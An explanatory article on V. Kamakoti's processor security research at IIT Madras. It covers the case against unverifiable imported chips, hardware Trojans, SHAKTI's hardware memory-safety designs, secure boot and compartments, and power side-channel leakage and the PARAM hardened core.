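# V. Kamakoti's hardware security research and its bearing on trustworthy AI systems

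## Why Kamakoti distrusts imported processors

Veezhinathan Kamakoti is an Indian computer scientist who works on computer architecture, chip design and information security. He earned his master's degree and doctorate at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), an engineering university in Chennai. He joined its faculty in 2001 and became its director in January 2022, according to IIT Madras' *Prof. V. Kamakoti*. He was still director in late July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is V Kamakoti?* (2026). He leads SHAKTI, the institute's family of open-source processors built on RISC-V. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of commands a processor obeys, that anyone may implement without paying a licence fee.

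Kamakoti also advises the government as a member of the National Security Advisory Board, which supplies long-term analysis to India's National Security Council. The government reconstituted the board on 30 April 2025, according to The Week's *Govt revamps NSAB appoints 6 new members* (2025). The Tribune's *National Security Advisory Board revamped, ex-R&AW chief Alok Joshi appointed head* lists him among the board's 15 members but misprints his initial. He had also served on an earlier board. StratNews Global reported that members normally serve two years, so his present term should run until about April 2027.

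Kamakoti has said in several interviews that a country cannot fully trust a processor whose design it cannot see. In 2026 India awarded him the Padma Shri, a civilian honour. According to Machinist, the citation describes the SHAKTI designs as "trusted silicon", a phrase that reflects this view.

### What a processor design is, and where attackers can reach it

A processor design begins with the instruction set. The microarchitecture is the arrangement of circuits that carries out those instructions, including a pipeline that works on several instructions at once, small fast memories called caches, and predictors that guess which instruction will come next. Two processors can implement the same instruction set with quite different microarchitectures. Engineers write the microarchitecture in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Software tools translate that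 code into a network of logic gates and then into a geometric layout. A factory, called a foundry or fab, prints the layout onto silicon, a packaging plant encases the chip, and a board maker wires it to the rest of the machine.

Kamakoti's group sorts attacks on this structure into three levels, which Menon presented in *Securing the Shakti Processors* (2019) at a workshop on microarchitectural security.

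- At the software level, attackers exploit mistakes in programs, for instance by writing past the end of a block of memory. SHAKTI's memory protection is a response to these attacks.
- At the level of the microarchitecture, one program can learn another's secrets from the time that cache accesses take. Meltdown and Spectre, two well-known attacks, exploit work that a processor does on a guess and then throws away.
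- At the level of physical hardware, an attacker with access to the device measures its power use or electromagnetic emissions, disturbs it to cause faults, or probes the wires that carry its data.

When Kamakoti explains why India should make its own processors, he talks about deliberate alteration of the circuit. Menon's list does not include this kind of attack. Every attack Menon lists works against a chip that the manufacturer built as its designers intended.

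### The black-box argument

Kamakoti made his argument most clearly to Business Line, an Indian newspaper, when IIT Madras announced Moushik, a SHAKTI chip meant for bank cards, surveillance cameras, voting machines and sensors. Imported processors are cheap and plentiful, but he said that a buyer who knows what one can do still has no way to rule out that it also does something unwanted. He repeated the point as director of IIT Madras in Outlook Business' *Reversing Brain Drain Is Crucial For India's Tech Self-Reliance*, saying that tests can confirm that a chip performs its intended functions, but it may still have others.

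A tester can show that a processor can encrypt a message with one successful run, but to show that it never leaks the key, they would have to check every input in every internal state. That is impractical because even a single instruction that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38.

A hardware Trojan exploits this gap. It is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture, that stays hidden until a trigger activates it, such as a particular number appearing on a particular set of wires. The payload is what the Trojan then does, such as disclosing a key, switching off a permission check or stopping the chip from working. The stage at which the attacker made the change, called the point of insertion, largely determines who could have noticed it. Jain, Zhou and Guin's *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*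 distinguishes combinational, sequential and analog Trojans. A combinational trigger needs certain values all at once, a sequential one needs certain events in order, and an analog one relies on a physical quantity such as accumulated charge.

Some arithmetic shows how well a trigger can hide. Suppose that a Trojan wakes when one specific 32-bit value appears, and that a tester feeds the chip a billion random values. The chance of hitting the trigger at least once is

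1 − (1 − 2^−32)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.21,

or about 21%. With a 64-bit trigger the same billion tests succeed with a probability of about 5 in 100 billion. A faster tester helps in one case and hardly at all in the other. At a billion tests a second, an even chance of finding the 32-bit value takes about three seconds; for the 64-bit value it takes about 400 years. And this is generous to the tester, because it assumes that the payload produces a visibly wrong answer. A Trojan that leaks a key through small changes in power use could fire in the middle of a test and leave every output correct.

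The black-box argument is logically sound, but it shows only that testing cannot rule out a Trojan, not that imported chips contain any. Kamakoti's other complaints about imports would hold even if every imported chip were free of Trojans. He told Business Line that security clearance for a foreign processor in a strategic application can take as long as 15 years, and that when a vendor drops support, the buyer has to purchase a new processor and reconfigure the whole system around it.

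### An open design, made in India

Kamakoti's remedy is a processor whose design Indian engineers can read in full and that Indian plants can make. He told Hebbar, in *Building India's Processor Ecosystem*, that the group conceived the project around 2012–13, while *SHAKTI*, a paper by Neel Gala, G. S. Madhusudan, Kamakoti and colleagues, dates its start to 2014. The dates are consistent if the first refers to the idea and the second to the launch. The group first tried OpenPOWER, found it less open than expected, and moved to RISC-V. Kamakoti and Madhusudan coordinated the work, Gala was the technical lead, and India's electronics ministry provided funding.

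The group publishes its hardware code under a BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the design without disclosing the changes. Claims about how much this openness improves security vary. Kamakoti told Hebbar that people could build boxes with "absolutely no blind spots". Gala and colleagues write that openness makes it extremely difficult for outsiders to add back-doors and Trojans. Oman Observer's *IIT-Madras develops ‘India’s first microprocessor’, Shakti* (2018), which reports IIT Madras's announcement of a chip made in India, says only that local design and fabrication reduce the risk. Of these claims, only the 2018 one holds up when each stage of making a chip is considered.

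Openness helps most with the source code, because anyone hiding a comparison with a secret 64-bit number in SHAKTI would have to put it in a file that strangers can read. Reading the code still doesn't prove that it hides nothing, and Gala and colleagues themselves call the complete verification of a processor "almost impossible" because the number of states to check grows exponentially. Their claim about Trojans also covers only outsiders, not dishonest contributors.

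However, several tools process SHAKTI's code before it becomes a chip. The designers write in Bluespec System Verilog, which a compiler turns into Verilog, a more common hardware language. Further tools then produce the gates and the layout. A corrupted tool at any of these steps could add circuitry that no engineer wrote. Kamakoti told Hebbar that an open-source design tool was essential for security, and that his group was contributing to OpenROAD, a project started by the American defence research agency DARPA to build such tools. The Bluespec compiler is now open source too, though the group has also had to use tools tied to particular foundries.

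A working chip also needs memory controllers, network interfaces and other blocks around its processor core, and designers often buy these from outside suppliers. SHAKTI publishes many such blocks, but Gala and colleagues also list the option to plug in proprietary ones as an advantage. A user who does so adds a part whose internal workings are hidden to an otherwise open design. In *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors*, written for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, Sahu (2024) considers the design stage particularly vulnerable because of bought-in blocks and design software.

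Publishing a processor's source code does not protect it from tampering at the foundry. Sahu describes how an attacker there could alter the photomasks that carry the layout, the metal wiring, or the doping (the impurities that set how each transistor behaves) without changing the published code. Intel made one SHAKTI chip, RISECREEK, on its 22-nanometre process, while the Semi-Conductor Laboratory, a government plant in Chandigarh, made others at 180 nanometres. All came from open code, but only the Chandigarh chips were fabricated under Indian control.

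Packaging and circuit boards give an attacker another opportunity, according to Sahu. Kamakoti described a domestic chain for these steps to Outlook Business. The laboratory in Chandigarh fabricated a SHAKTI chip, a Tata facility in Karnataka packaged it, a company in Gujarat made the circuit board, and the board came back to IIT Madras for assembly. This chain puts each step under Indian law and within reach of Indian inspectors. It does not stop an insider at one of those plants from tampering, so it mostly changes whom the buyer has to trust.

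Kamakoti argues for Indian fabs on grounds of supply as well as security. He told Outlook Business that a foreign foundry serves its large, long-term customers first, so a small buyer may have to wait or may lose access. He welcomed the Tata Group's planned 28-nanometre plant and wanted the Chandigarh laboratory to move from 180 nanometres to 90 or even 45.

The 180-nanometre process, named for a rough measure of transistor size, looks very old. Samsung and TSMC had reached 5 nanometres by the time of the Moushik interview. Kamakoti answered that thousands of devices work well on the older process and that size matters little in a washing machine or a surveillance camera. At a volume of a million, he said, the chips could sell for 50 cents each, the same as imports. This is a fair defence of Moushik, since an old process is good enough for a bank card, but it doesn't apply to phones, servers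 or other machines that need the densest chips. For those, India would still depend on foreign foundries even with the 28-nanometre plant.

### Testing for accidents and testing for sabotage

Kamakoti came to this subject from chip testing. RankDBLP's *V. Kamakoti*, an index of 110 of his papers, shows a long run of papers from 2003 onwards at conferences on testing and design. IIT Madras' *V. Kamakoti Home Page* lists a course on digital system testing that he taught as recently as 2024.

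A good example of this work is *Automatic Constraint Based Test Generation for Behavioral HDL Models* (Hari, Konda and colleagues, 2008), a paper in *IEEE Transactions on VLSI Systems* from a joint project of Kamakoti's group and Intel. Engineers usually generated millions of random tests, and the paper starts from the fact that these could still miss rare combinations of events. For example, an instruction may need a register value that another instruction has not finished producing, while its memory access also misses the page it needs.

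Hari and colleagues' method works backwards from the scenario an engineer wants to test. A program reads the Verilog description of the design, builds a graph of its operations and signals, removes redundant nodes and converts the rest into constraints on whole numbers. The engineer describes the scenario as further constraints, and a solver searches for values that satisfy both sets. Those values are the test. The method treats a 32-bit word as one variable instead of 32, which keeps the search smaller. Where the design uses a single bit, the method recovers it by integer division, so bit *k* of a word *a* is ⌊*a*/2^*k*⌋ mod 2. Hari and colleagues applied the method to a protocol that keeps the caches of several processors consistent, and to a 16-bit version of DLX, a textbook processor with a five-stage pipeline. They generated tests for pipeline conflicts and cache misses that unfold over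 several clock cycles.

If the Trojan in the example above were written in the Verilog as a comparison with a secret 64-bit constant, the engineer could ask a solver for an input that makes the comparison true. The solver could work out the value from the code without 400 years of guessing. But the engineer would first have to suspect that comparison. And if the foundry added it, the solver couldn't find it, because it wouldn't be in the Verilog.

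Factory tests have the same weakness. Stuck-at tests, the subject of a 2017 paper by Kamakoti and others, check whether any wire in a finished chip is stuck at 0 or 1. Test software derives the inputs from the intended circuit, so it produces no test for gates that an attacker has added. An attacker can also study the test plan and choose a trigger outside it, whereas defects caused by dust occur regardless of the plan. Another approach is to measure the chip's power use and look for the small amount drawn by extra gates, but *Hardware Malicious Circuit Identification using Self Referencing Approach* (2017) notes that normal variation between chips makes this check less sensitive.

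SHAKTI's verification is meant to find design errors. Gala and colleagues estimate that verification takes 60 to 65% of a typical processor's development time. Their tools generate random programs, run them on the design, and compare its state after every instruction with a reference model's. The comparison also works on fabricated chips. It would catch a Trojan that corrupted a result during the run, but not one that stayed dormant.

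Trojans seem to be a motive for Kamakoti's recent research, but he does not seem to have worked much on detecting them himself. IIT Madras' *Veezhinathan Kamakoti* lists 140 publications. The twenty newest, from 2017 to 2022, include papers on malware, encrypted web traffic, cache attacks and power leakage, but none on finding Trojans. A 2025 paper is also about malware.

### Few confirmed cases

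Sahu's survey takes the danger of hardware Trojans seriously but reports a "striking lack" of publicly confirmed backdoors in real chips, which gives sceptics a fair objection. It offers four reasons for this lack: well-designed backdoors are extremely hard to detect, the risk to the attacker is high compared with the payoff, an attacker can disguise a backdoor as an accidental flaw, and the hardware industry is reluctant to disclose such flaws.

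Difficult detection, disguise and secrecy would all explain why existing backdoors stay unknown, but the poor payoff suggests that there are few to find. A foundry caught sabotaging its customers' chips could lose its business, and an attacker can often get the same data through ordinary software flaws at much lower risk. The public record is not enough to determine which explanation matters more. The risk is probably too small to warrant a new processor for a washing machine, but the precaution is easier to justify for the defence and nuclear installations that IIT Madras had in mind in 2018, where a single successful attack could cause serious harm.

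Buyers could also look inside the chips they import. Debdeep Mukhopadhyay, a computer scientist at IIT Kharagpur, runs a laboratory that examines chips with scanning electron microscopes and X-rays. "You cannot trust what you cannot inspect," he told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. Inspection can find changes that would not be visible in source code, but laboratories like his can handle only one chip at a time, and covering a country's imports would take automation and a great deal of money. If an attacker altered only part of a batch, a clean result for one chip is also weak evidence that the others are unaltered.

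Inspection and open design work better together. An inspector who photographs a closed chip may have no trustworthy layout to compare the image with, and a few hundred extra transistors do not stand out among billions. With an open processor, the inspector can start from the published code and the layout made from it. An old manufacturing process also helps, because 180-nanometre features are much easier to image than 5-nanometre ones.

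## How SHAKTI processors stop memory attacks

An open design helps buyers inspect a chip, but it doesn't prevent errors in the software the chip runs. *RV-CURE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a memory-safe RISC-V processor, cites studies by Microsoft and Google that traced about 70% of security vulnerabilities to errors in how programs use memory. Kamakoti and his IIT Madras colleague Chester Rebeiro co-wrote papers on two processor designs that catch these errors in hardware, Shakti-T (2017) and Shakti-MS (2019).

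### Two ways to misuse a pointer

C programs refer to memory through pointers, which are variables that hold addresses. C does not check that an address is still valid when a program uses it. The fragment below contains a spatial memory error, which is an access outside the bounds of the object that a pointer refers to.

```c
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);   /* copies all of the input, however long */
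```

The `name` array has room for 16 characters, and any characters beyond that overwrite whatever is next to it in memory. Local variables such as `name` are stored on the stack, where the program also keeps the return address, which is where the processor jumps when the current function ends. An attacker who sends a long enough input can overwrite that address and choose what the device runs next.

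A temporal memory error is an access to memory that the program has already freed or that has gone out of scope:

```c
int *p = malloc(40);   /* reserve 40 bytes */
int *q = p;            /* a second pointer to the same block */
free(p);               /* give the block back */
int y = *q;            /* read it anyway */
```

After the call to `free`, another part of the program may receive the same block and fill it with data from the network. If the program then uses `q` to read the address of a function to call, it calls whatever function the attacker has chosen.

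Many small devices run a real-time operating system without virtual memory. Menon points out that every task on such a system can access all of physical memory. A single memory bug, such as a buffer overflow, can therefore expose the whole device. Common defences make the attack harder without removing the bug. For example, many systems load code at random addresses so that attackers don't know where to jump, but Das, Unnithan and colleagues note in *SHAKTI-MS* that the overflow still happens and that attackers have found ways around the randomisation. They also consider it infeasible to rewrite all existing C code in safer languages, so they put memory-safety checks into the processor.

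### Shakti-T: a tag bit and a table of bounds

Arjun Menon, Subadra Murugan, Rebeiro, Neel Gala and Kamakoti presented *Shakti-T* (2017) as a single hardware framework against both kinds of error. An ordinary processor cannot tell whether a 64-bit word holds a pointer or a number. Shakti-T adds one bit to every word in memory, set to 1 for a pointer and 0 for data or instructions.

The lower 48 bits of a pointer hold the address, and the upper 16 bits hold a pointer identifier. The identifier is an offset into a region called the Pointer Limits Memory, which stores each object's base and bound, the lowest and highest addresses that the program may use. A new control register holds the address where this region starts. The processor keeps the identifiers and limits of the pointers it is currently using in a small table beside its registers, so it doesn't have to read memory for every check.

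The processor also has to work out a tag for the result of every calculation, or a program could turn any number into a pointer. Menon gives these examples of the rules:

| Operation | Tag of the result |
|---|---|
| Pointer plus a constant or data | Pointer |
| Pointer minus pointer | Data |
| Pointer multiplied by anything | None: the processor raises an exception |

They follow how programs use addresses. Adding 8 to a pointer moves it along an array, and subtracting one pointer from another gives the distance between them, which is a plain number. Programs have no sensible reason to multiply an address.

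All copies of a pointer carry the same identifier, so they share one entry in the table. When the program frees the object, invalidating that entry disables every copy at once. But 16 bits allow only 65,536 identifiers, so a long-running program would have to reuse them, and an old pointer to a freed object could then match a new object.

Menon puts the added delay at 1.5% or slightly more, though Das and colleagues list it as zero. They object instead to the software, which they call extremely complex, and to the extra table and tag bits.

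### Shakti-MS: the limits travel with the pointer

Das and colleagues, again including Menon, Rebeiro and Kamakoti, presented *SHAKTI-MS* (2019) in June of that year at LCTES, a conference on embedded systems. Shakti-MS has no tag bits and no table of bounds. It uses fat pointers instead, which store a memory address together with the data needed to check whether its use is allowed. Each is 128 bits long and has four 32-bit fields:

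- `pointer`, the address that the program wants to use
- `base`, the address of a random number called a cookie
- `bound`, the address where the object ends
- `id_hash`, a short fingerprint of the cookie

Each block on the heap, the memory a program reserves with `malloc`, has its own 64-bit cookie. All the variables of one function call on the stack share a cookie, and global variables share another. When the program frees a block or returns from a function, it overwrites the cookie with a new random number, so the fingerprints in old pointers no longer match.

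Two new instructions do the work. The `hash` instruction reads the cookie at a given address and returns its 32-bit fingerprint. The `val` instruction takes a fat pointer and raises an exception unless all three of these conditions hold:

1. base ≠ 0
2. id_hash = hash(memory[base])
3. base ≤ pointer < bound

The fingerprint makes forgery harder, because an attacker who has seen a cookie still doesn't know how the processor hashes it. A member of the team writes in a blog post, also titled *SHAKTI-MS*, that the hash is meant to start from a random value chosen at each boot. In the post, `hash` itself writes the random cookie, whereas in the conference paper separate code does that.

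The team added a pass to LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, that inserts these instructions automatically. The pass turns pointers into fat pointers and puts a `val` before every load and store. It also replaces `malloc` and `free` with `safemalloc` and `safefree`, and adds code at the start and end of each function to create and destroy the stack cookie. Programs compiled without the pass still run on the processor, but without this protection.

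Suppose that the temporal example above runs on Shakti-MS, and that the allocator finds free space at address 1000.

1. The program asks for 40 bytes, enough for ten integers. `safemalloc` reserves 48, writes a cookie into bytes 1000 to 1007 and returns a fat pointer with base 1000, pointer 1008 and bound 1048. Copying `p` to `q` copies all four fields.
2. The program tries to read `q[10]`, an eleventh integer. Its address is 1008 + 10 × 4 = 1048, which is not below the bound, so `val` raises an exception before the read happens.
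3. Suppose instead that the program makes no such mistake and frees `p`. `safefree` checks the pointer, releases the block and replaces the cookie.
4. The program reads `*q`. Address 1008 is still within the old limits, but the fingerprint in `q` belongs to the old cookie, and `val` raises an exception.

The last check also works if another part of the program has since received the same block, because `safemalloc` will have written a new cookie there. A scheme that only tracks which addresses are in use would accept `q`. With a good hash, the chance that a new cookie has the old fingerprint is 1 in 2^32, or about 1 in 4.3 billion.

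### What the protection costs

Das and colleagues added the instructions to a C-class core, the mid-range SHAKTI design that can run Linux. On an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can run a processor design before manufacture, the change needed 700 more look-up tables, the chip's basic logic units. IIT Madras' *SHAKTI Processors Overview* lists an ordinary C-class core at under 20,000 on a different FPGA, so the increase is a few per cent. In a layout for a 55-nanometre process, the change needed 4,100 more cells, the ready-made blocks that make up a chip. It did not lower the clock speed. Programs grew by 11% on average and took 13% longer to run.

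The 13% figure comes from 15 small programs. Three of them, the chess program *sjeng* and two versions of a random-number generator, are from SPEC, a standard benchmark suite. The team used only SPEC programs that its compiler could handle. Four others, including *crackaddr* and *mime2*, come from a public collection of buffer overflows. The rest include merge sort, tree traversal and MD5 hashing. The plotted runs took at most two million cycles each, which is a few milliseconds on a C-class core. Large programs that use memory less predictably might slow down more, since each `val` also has to fetch a cookie.

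Even so, 13% compares well with the alternatives. Das and colleagues cite about 116% for a software-only approach that covers both kinds of error, and Menon estimates that programs run 1.2 to 1.5 times slower in OCaml, a memory-safe language, than in C.

The team also ran about 1,100 small test programs, some correct and some vulnerable, and reports that Shakti-MS found every vulnerability "it was designed to address". That wording excludes two kinds of error that Shakti-MS missed. It did not detect overflows from an array into a later field of the same structure, because both lie within the same object. It also missed errors in programs with several threads, perhaps because one thread can free an object after a second has checked its pointer but before the second uses it.

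Memory use depends on how many pointers refer to the same object. The table includes Watchdog, a 2012 design that keeps its checking data in a separate shadow memory and slows programs by about 25%.

| Design | Bits for *n* pointers | One pointer | Ten pointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakti-T | 64*n* + 128 | 192 | 768 |
| Shakti-MS | 128*n* + 64 | 192 | 1,344 |
| Watchdog | 256*n* + 64 | 320 | 2,624 |

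By the formula, Shakti-T uses the least memory because its pointers share one pair of limits, while Shakti-MS copies the limits into each pointer. But the formula leaves out Shakti-T's tag bits. Adding one tag bit for every 64 bits of memory takes about 1.6% more memory, or 2 megabytes on a device with 128 megabytes, even if most of the memory holds no pointers. Shakti-MS could well use less memory for a program with few pointers and a lot of data.

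### Where the checks stop

On the stack, `base` is the address of the shared cookie, not the start of the object. A pointer can therefore move down from its own array into other variables of the same function without failing the check. If a password flag lies between the cookie and the array, a negative index could change it. The limit is looser because the design uses one cookie for both checks. The compiler warns about pointer decrements, but the programmer has to rewrite the code or decide that it is safe.

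The heap has a smaller version of this gap. In the example above, `p[-1]` is at address 1004, inside the cookie, and the published check allows it. The check also tests only the first byte of an access, so a four-byte read that starts on the last byte of a block would pass. Menon's slides from a few months later show a version that keeps the cookie below the base and accounts for the size of the access.

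Calls to libraries outside the protected program are a bigger problem. The compiler checks the fat pointer once, reduces it to a plain address and passes that to the library. It adds length checks for a few functions known to be unsafe, such as `strcpy`, but other unprotected library functions can still run past the end of a buffer.

Such a library could also corrupt the fat pointers, which are ordinary data in memory. The fingerprint depends only on the cookie, so an attacker who raised the `bound` field and left `base` and `id_hash` unchanged would have a pointer that passes `val` but reaches much further than it should. Shakti-T's tags are meant to prevent this kind of forgery.

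### CHERI, the main rival

CHERI, developed at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces addresses with capabilities. The FreeBSD Foundation (2025) describes a capability as an unforgeable value that authorises access to a range of memory. As in Shakti-T, a hidden tag bit marks each valid capability, and the hardware clears the bit when ordinary data overwrites the capability.

CHERI gives stronger protection than Shakti-MS but demands more of the software. Kim and colleagues argue that CHERI's designers changed almost the whole system and gave up compatibility with existing code, and that this is why Arm built a prototype board, Morello, instead of adding CHERI to its main products. Their own design, RV-CURE, is closer to Shakti-T. It puts a 16-bit tag in the upper part of each pointer and uses the tag to find the pointer's limits in a table. On FPGAs running Linux, RV-CURE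 slowed programs from the much larger SPEC 2017 suite by 10.8%, which is better evidence than the Shakti-MS figure.

CHERI is now well ahead of Shakti-MS on small devices. Amar, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe CHERIoT, a version for chips with less than 256 kilobytes of memory. It catches every use-after-free error, whereas Shakti-MS catches them only with high probability. The CHERIoT Platform (2025) released version 1.0 in November 2025, when the British company SCI Semiconductor was waiting for its first ICENI chips to arrive from the factory. *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026) reports that the company raised the money to scale up production, though Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the range as in development that November.

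Standardisation has been slower. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* set a target of August 2025 for final approval, but ServeTheHome still listed the CHERI variant as unfinished in 2026. Once it is finished, makers of SHAKTI chips will have a standard alternative to instructions that only their own compiler supports.

### Secure boot, memory regions and compartments

Fat pointers are one part of SHAKTI's security plan. In 2022 Kamakoti reported in *Design of SHAKTI based secure Microprocessor* that the C-class also had secure boot, physical memory protection, compartments and support for a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system.

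Secure boot stops a device from starting altered software. The manufacturer computes a hash of each program image and signs the hash with a private key. At power-on, a circuit in the processor computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. The boot software then checks the operating system's kernel in the same way. The circuit and its key are the root of trust, the small part that every later check depends on. A matching signature shows that nobody has changed the code since the manufacturer signed it, but the code can still contain the `strcpy` bug above. IIT Madras therefore overstates the result when it says that code with a matching signature "doesn't have any vulnerability".

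Physical memory protection, a standard RISC-V feature, limits the damage from a memory bug. Software can define up to 16 regions of memory and set whether a task may read, write or execute each one. An operating system can also place a small forbidden zone at the end of each task's stack to stop an overflow that reaches it. Menon warns that this won't catch every overflow, since a write can jump over the zone.

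The developer assigns each function in a program to a compartment, and a table records which compartments may call which others. The compiler puts a new instruction, `checkcap`, at the start of every function, and the processor raises an exception if the instruction's compartment number doesn't match the current one. An attacker then can't use a bug in the code that draws the screen to call the code that handles keys.

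A separation kernel, which is a very small operating system, similarly isolates whole programs in partitions and lets them communicate only through approved channels. Kamakoti's team ran an Indian separation kernel using the C-class processor's hypervisor mode, but on an FPGA rather than a fabricated chip.

### What has reached silicon

*Securing the foundations* (Sivaramakrishnan, 2024) presents FIDES, the nearest thing to a complete system. FIDES combines `val` and `checkcap` on a SHAKTI processor and runs programs written mostly in OCaml. OCaml code is already memory-safe, so FIDES uses fat pointers only for the C libraries those programs call.

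Sivaramakrishnan's test case was a voting machine, with separate compartments for the main program, vote handling, cryptography, the user interface and OCaml's standard library. The library was a problem because its functions often call back into the code that used them. If the library had permission to call the vote handler, the user interface could use the library to reach the votes. FIDES therefore gives the library whatever permissions its current caller has. The processor also keeps a protected copy of return addresses for calls between compartments.

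The voting program grew by 4% and needed 23% more cycles, and the hardware used 6.1% more look-up tables. FIDES also has gaps, because a compartment can always access an object once it has been shared with it, and the design depends on OCaml's runtime being correct. FIDES, too, ran on an FPGA. Sivaramakrishnan lists "exotic" hardware among its limitations and asks whether Arm's memory tagging, which is already available commercially, could replace the fat pointers.

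Manufacturers have since made SHAKTI chips with simpler protections. In February 2025 IIT Madras and the Indian space agency ISRO booted IRIS, a 64-bit SHAKTI chip for spacecraft. Its fault-tolerant memory guards against accidental errors, not attacks.

The most advanced commercial example is the Secure IoT chip (S2401) from Mindgrove, a start-up that grew out of the SHAKTI project. Its C-class core runs at up to 700 megahertz. *India's First Commercial-Grade High-Performance Microcontroller* (Raj, 2026) lists encryption circuits, a random-number generator, write-once memory and physical memory protection, and Design & Reuse adds secure boot. *Mindgrove Debuts RISC-V Prototype MCU* (Jain) reported that the chip used TSMC's 28-nanometre process and that production would start in late 2024. Production was still about to start in May 2026, according to *Mindgrove to begin commercial production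 of its Secure IoT chip* (Singh, 2026).

None of these descriptions mentions fat pointers or `checkcap`, so no manufactured SHAKTI chip appears to have combined them with secure boot. A smart meter built on the S2401 could reject altered firmware and confine an overflow to one region of memory, but the overflow could still overwrite a neighbouring variable or a return address in that region.

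## How the group measures and reduces leakage from chips

A program that passes every pointer check can still leak secret data, because a chip's power use and timing depend on the data it handles. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals such data. Researchers at IIT Madras, most of them working with Rebeiro and some with Kamakoti, have studied leakage through the power supply and shared caches.

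### How power use reveals a key

Changing a wire in a chip from 0 to 1 takes a little energy. A register that goes from 0000 to 0111 changes three bits, so it draws more power than one that goes from 0000 to 0001. Attackers usually model this power draw with either the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between two values, or the Hamming weight, which is the number of 1s in a single value.

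One measurement reveals little, because the rest of the chip draws power too. Differential power analysis, which Paul Kocher and colleagues published in 1999, overcomes this by statistically analyzing many measurements. Suppose a device encrypts messages with AES-128, a standard cipher with a 16-byte key. Early on, it combines each message byte *p* with a key byte *k* by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. It then looks up the result in a public table *S*.

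1. The attacker records the device's power use, called a trace, while it encrypts thousands of known messages.
2. For each of the 256 possible values of *k*, the attacker calculates *S*(*p* ⊕ *k*) for every message and predicts the power use from the number of 1s.
3. The attacker correlates each set of predictions with the traces. With enough traces, the correct value of *k* stands out.
4. The attacker repeats this for the other 15 bytes.

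Guessing the key one byte at a time takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while there are 2^128 possible whole keys. The attack doesn't require a bug. The device always produces the right ciphertext, so it would pass a test that compares its output with a reference model.

### Scoring each part of a processor

Designers can hide differences in power use with special gates or by mixing secrets with random numbers. These defences use a lot of resources, so designers usually apply them only to the encryption circuits. In *PARAM* (2019), Muhammad Arsath K F, Vinod Ganesan, Rahul Bodduna and Rebeiro tried to protect a whole processor instead. Kamakoti was not an author, but they started from his project's C-class core.

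The group first had to find where the core leaked. Their tool, PLAN, simulates the processor and gives each module a side-channel vulnerability factor, a metric from 2012. PLAN runs a program on many inputs and records, for each run, a secret intermediate value, such as *S*(*p* ⊕ *k*), and the bits on the module's wires and registers. For each pair of runs, it then counts how many bits differ between the secret values and how many differ between the recorded signals. The factor is the correlation between the two sets of counts.

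Three inputs are enough to show the calculation:

| Inputs compared | Secrets | Distance | Signals | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0000, 0001 | 1 | 1000, 1001 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0000, 0111 | 3 | 1000, 1111 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0001, 0111 | 2 | 1001, 1111 | 2 |

Both lists are 1, 3, 2, so the correlation is 1 and the module leaks fully. The signals never equal the secrets, since their first bit is always 1, but this constant bit doesn't hide anything because the attacker only needs signals that change when the secret changes.

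Three inputs would be far too few in practice. Uninformed guesses could easily produce the signals 0110, 1001 and 0100, which would give distances of 4, 1 and 3 and a correlation of −0.98.

PLAN ignores the minus sign, so these arbitrary signals would score 0.98 by chance. A hundred inputs give 4,950 pairs, which makes such a high score by chance much less likely. PLAN calculates the factor for every clock cycle and keeps the highest value.

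### Leaks in units the program never used

Arsath K F and colleagues ran AES-128 on the C-class core and scored the core's 430 modules for leakage, which took about five hours on a desktop computer. The register file scored 1.0, and the data cache and arithmetic unit each scored 0.99. The instruction cache scored 0, presumably because this program fetches the same instructions whatever the key is.

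The floating-point unit and the multiply-divide unit also scored 1.0, and the branch predictor scored 0.95. This was odd, because the program did no floating-point arithmetic, multiplication or division, and none of its branches depended on the key.

The cause was SHAKTI's Bluespec compiler. The designers had intended a switch in front of each unit's register, so that numbers would reach only the unit that needed them. The compiler put the switch after the register instead, so every unit stored the numbers and the idle ones discarded them. The results were still correct, but the key-dependent values now affected power use in several more places. The compiler didn't take leakage into account, but nobody had tampered with it, unlike in the attacks on design tools discussed earlier.

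Small changes to the Bluespec code fixed this by making idle units store a constant. The caches and registers needed a different fix because they have to hold secret data. PARAM, the hardened processor, keeps that data scrambled and unscrambles it only when an instruction computes with it. It then scrambles the result before storing it.

PARAM also scrambles the part of each address that selects a place in the data cache. The team had found that addresses leaked more than data did, probably because an address affects a larger part of the cache. The scrambler splits 32 bits into two halves and mixes them in four rounds, using a key that the processor generates and never exposes. Software can request a new key, and the processor then rescrambles its registers and empties the cache.

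### What PARAM achieved and what it cost

The team ran both processors on an FPGA board and attacked them with differential power analysis. The attack recovered the AES key from the original core after 62,319 traces on average, but recovered no part of the key from PARAM after a million traces.

This is good evidence that PARAM resists that particular attack, but it doesn't prove that PARAM has no leaks. Buhan, Batina and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, their survey of design tools, that statistical tests can confirm a leak but can't confirm that there is none.

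Arsath K F and colleagues measured a rise in look-up tables from 51,000 to 73,000 and a fall in maximum frequency from 48 to 33 megahertz. Menon's slides from October 2019 give similar figures of 43% more area and a 33% lower clock frequency. Each instruction takes as many cycles as before, so a program could take up to 45% longer. Arsath K F and colleagues call the overheads "minimal". They are small compared with those of special gates, which typically add over 100%, but they are not minimal for a whole processor. Menon also states in the slides that the frequency loss could be cut to under 5%, but does not explain how. Arsath K F and colleagues suggest a more efficient scrambler and more pipeline stages, but had not built either.

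The paper also lists several gaps:

- The arithmetic unit still leaks, because it has to work on unscrambled data.
- PLAN detects only linear relationships between secrets and signals, and ignores the small current that transistors draw when they aren't switching.
- PLAN examines the design before the later tools turn it into gates and a layout, so it misses any leaks they add. The team estimated that simulating the finished layout of the whole core would take over a month.
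- PARAM doesn't hide which path a program takes. If a program does an extra multiplication whenever a key bit is 1, an attacker may be able to read the key from the pattern of operations.

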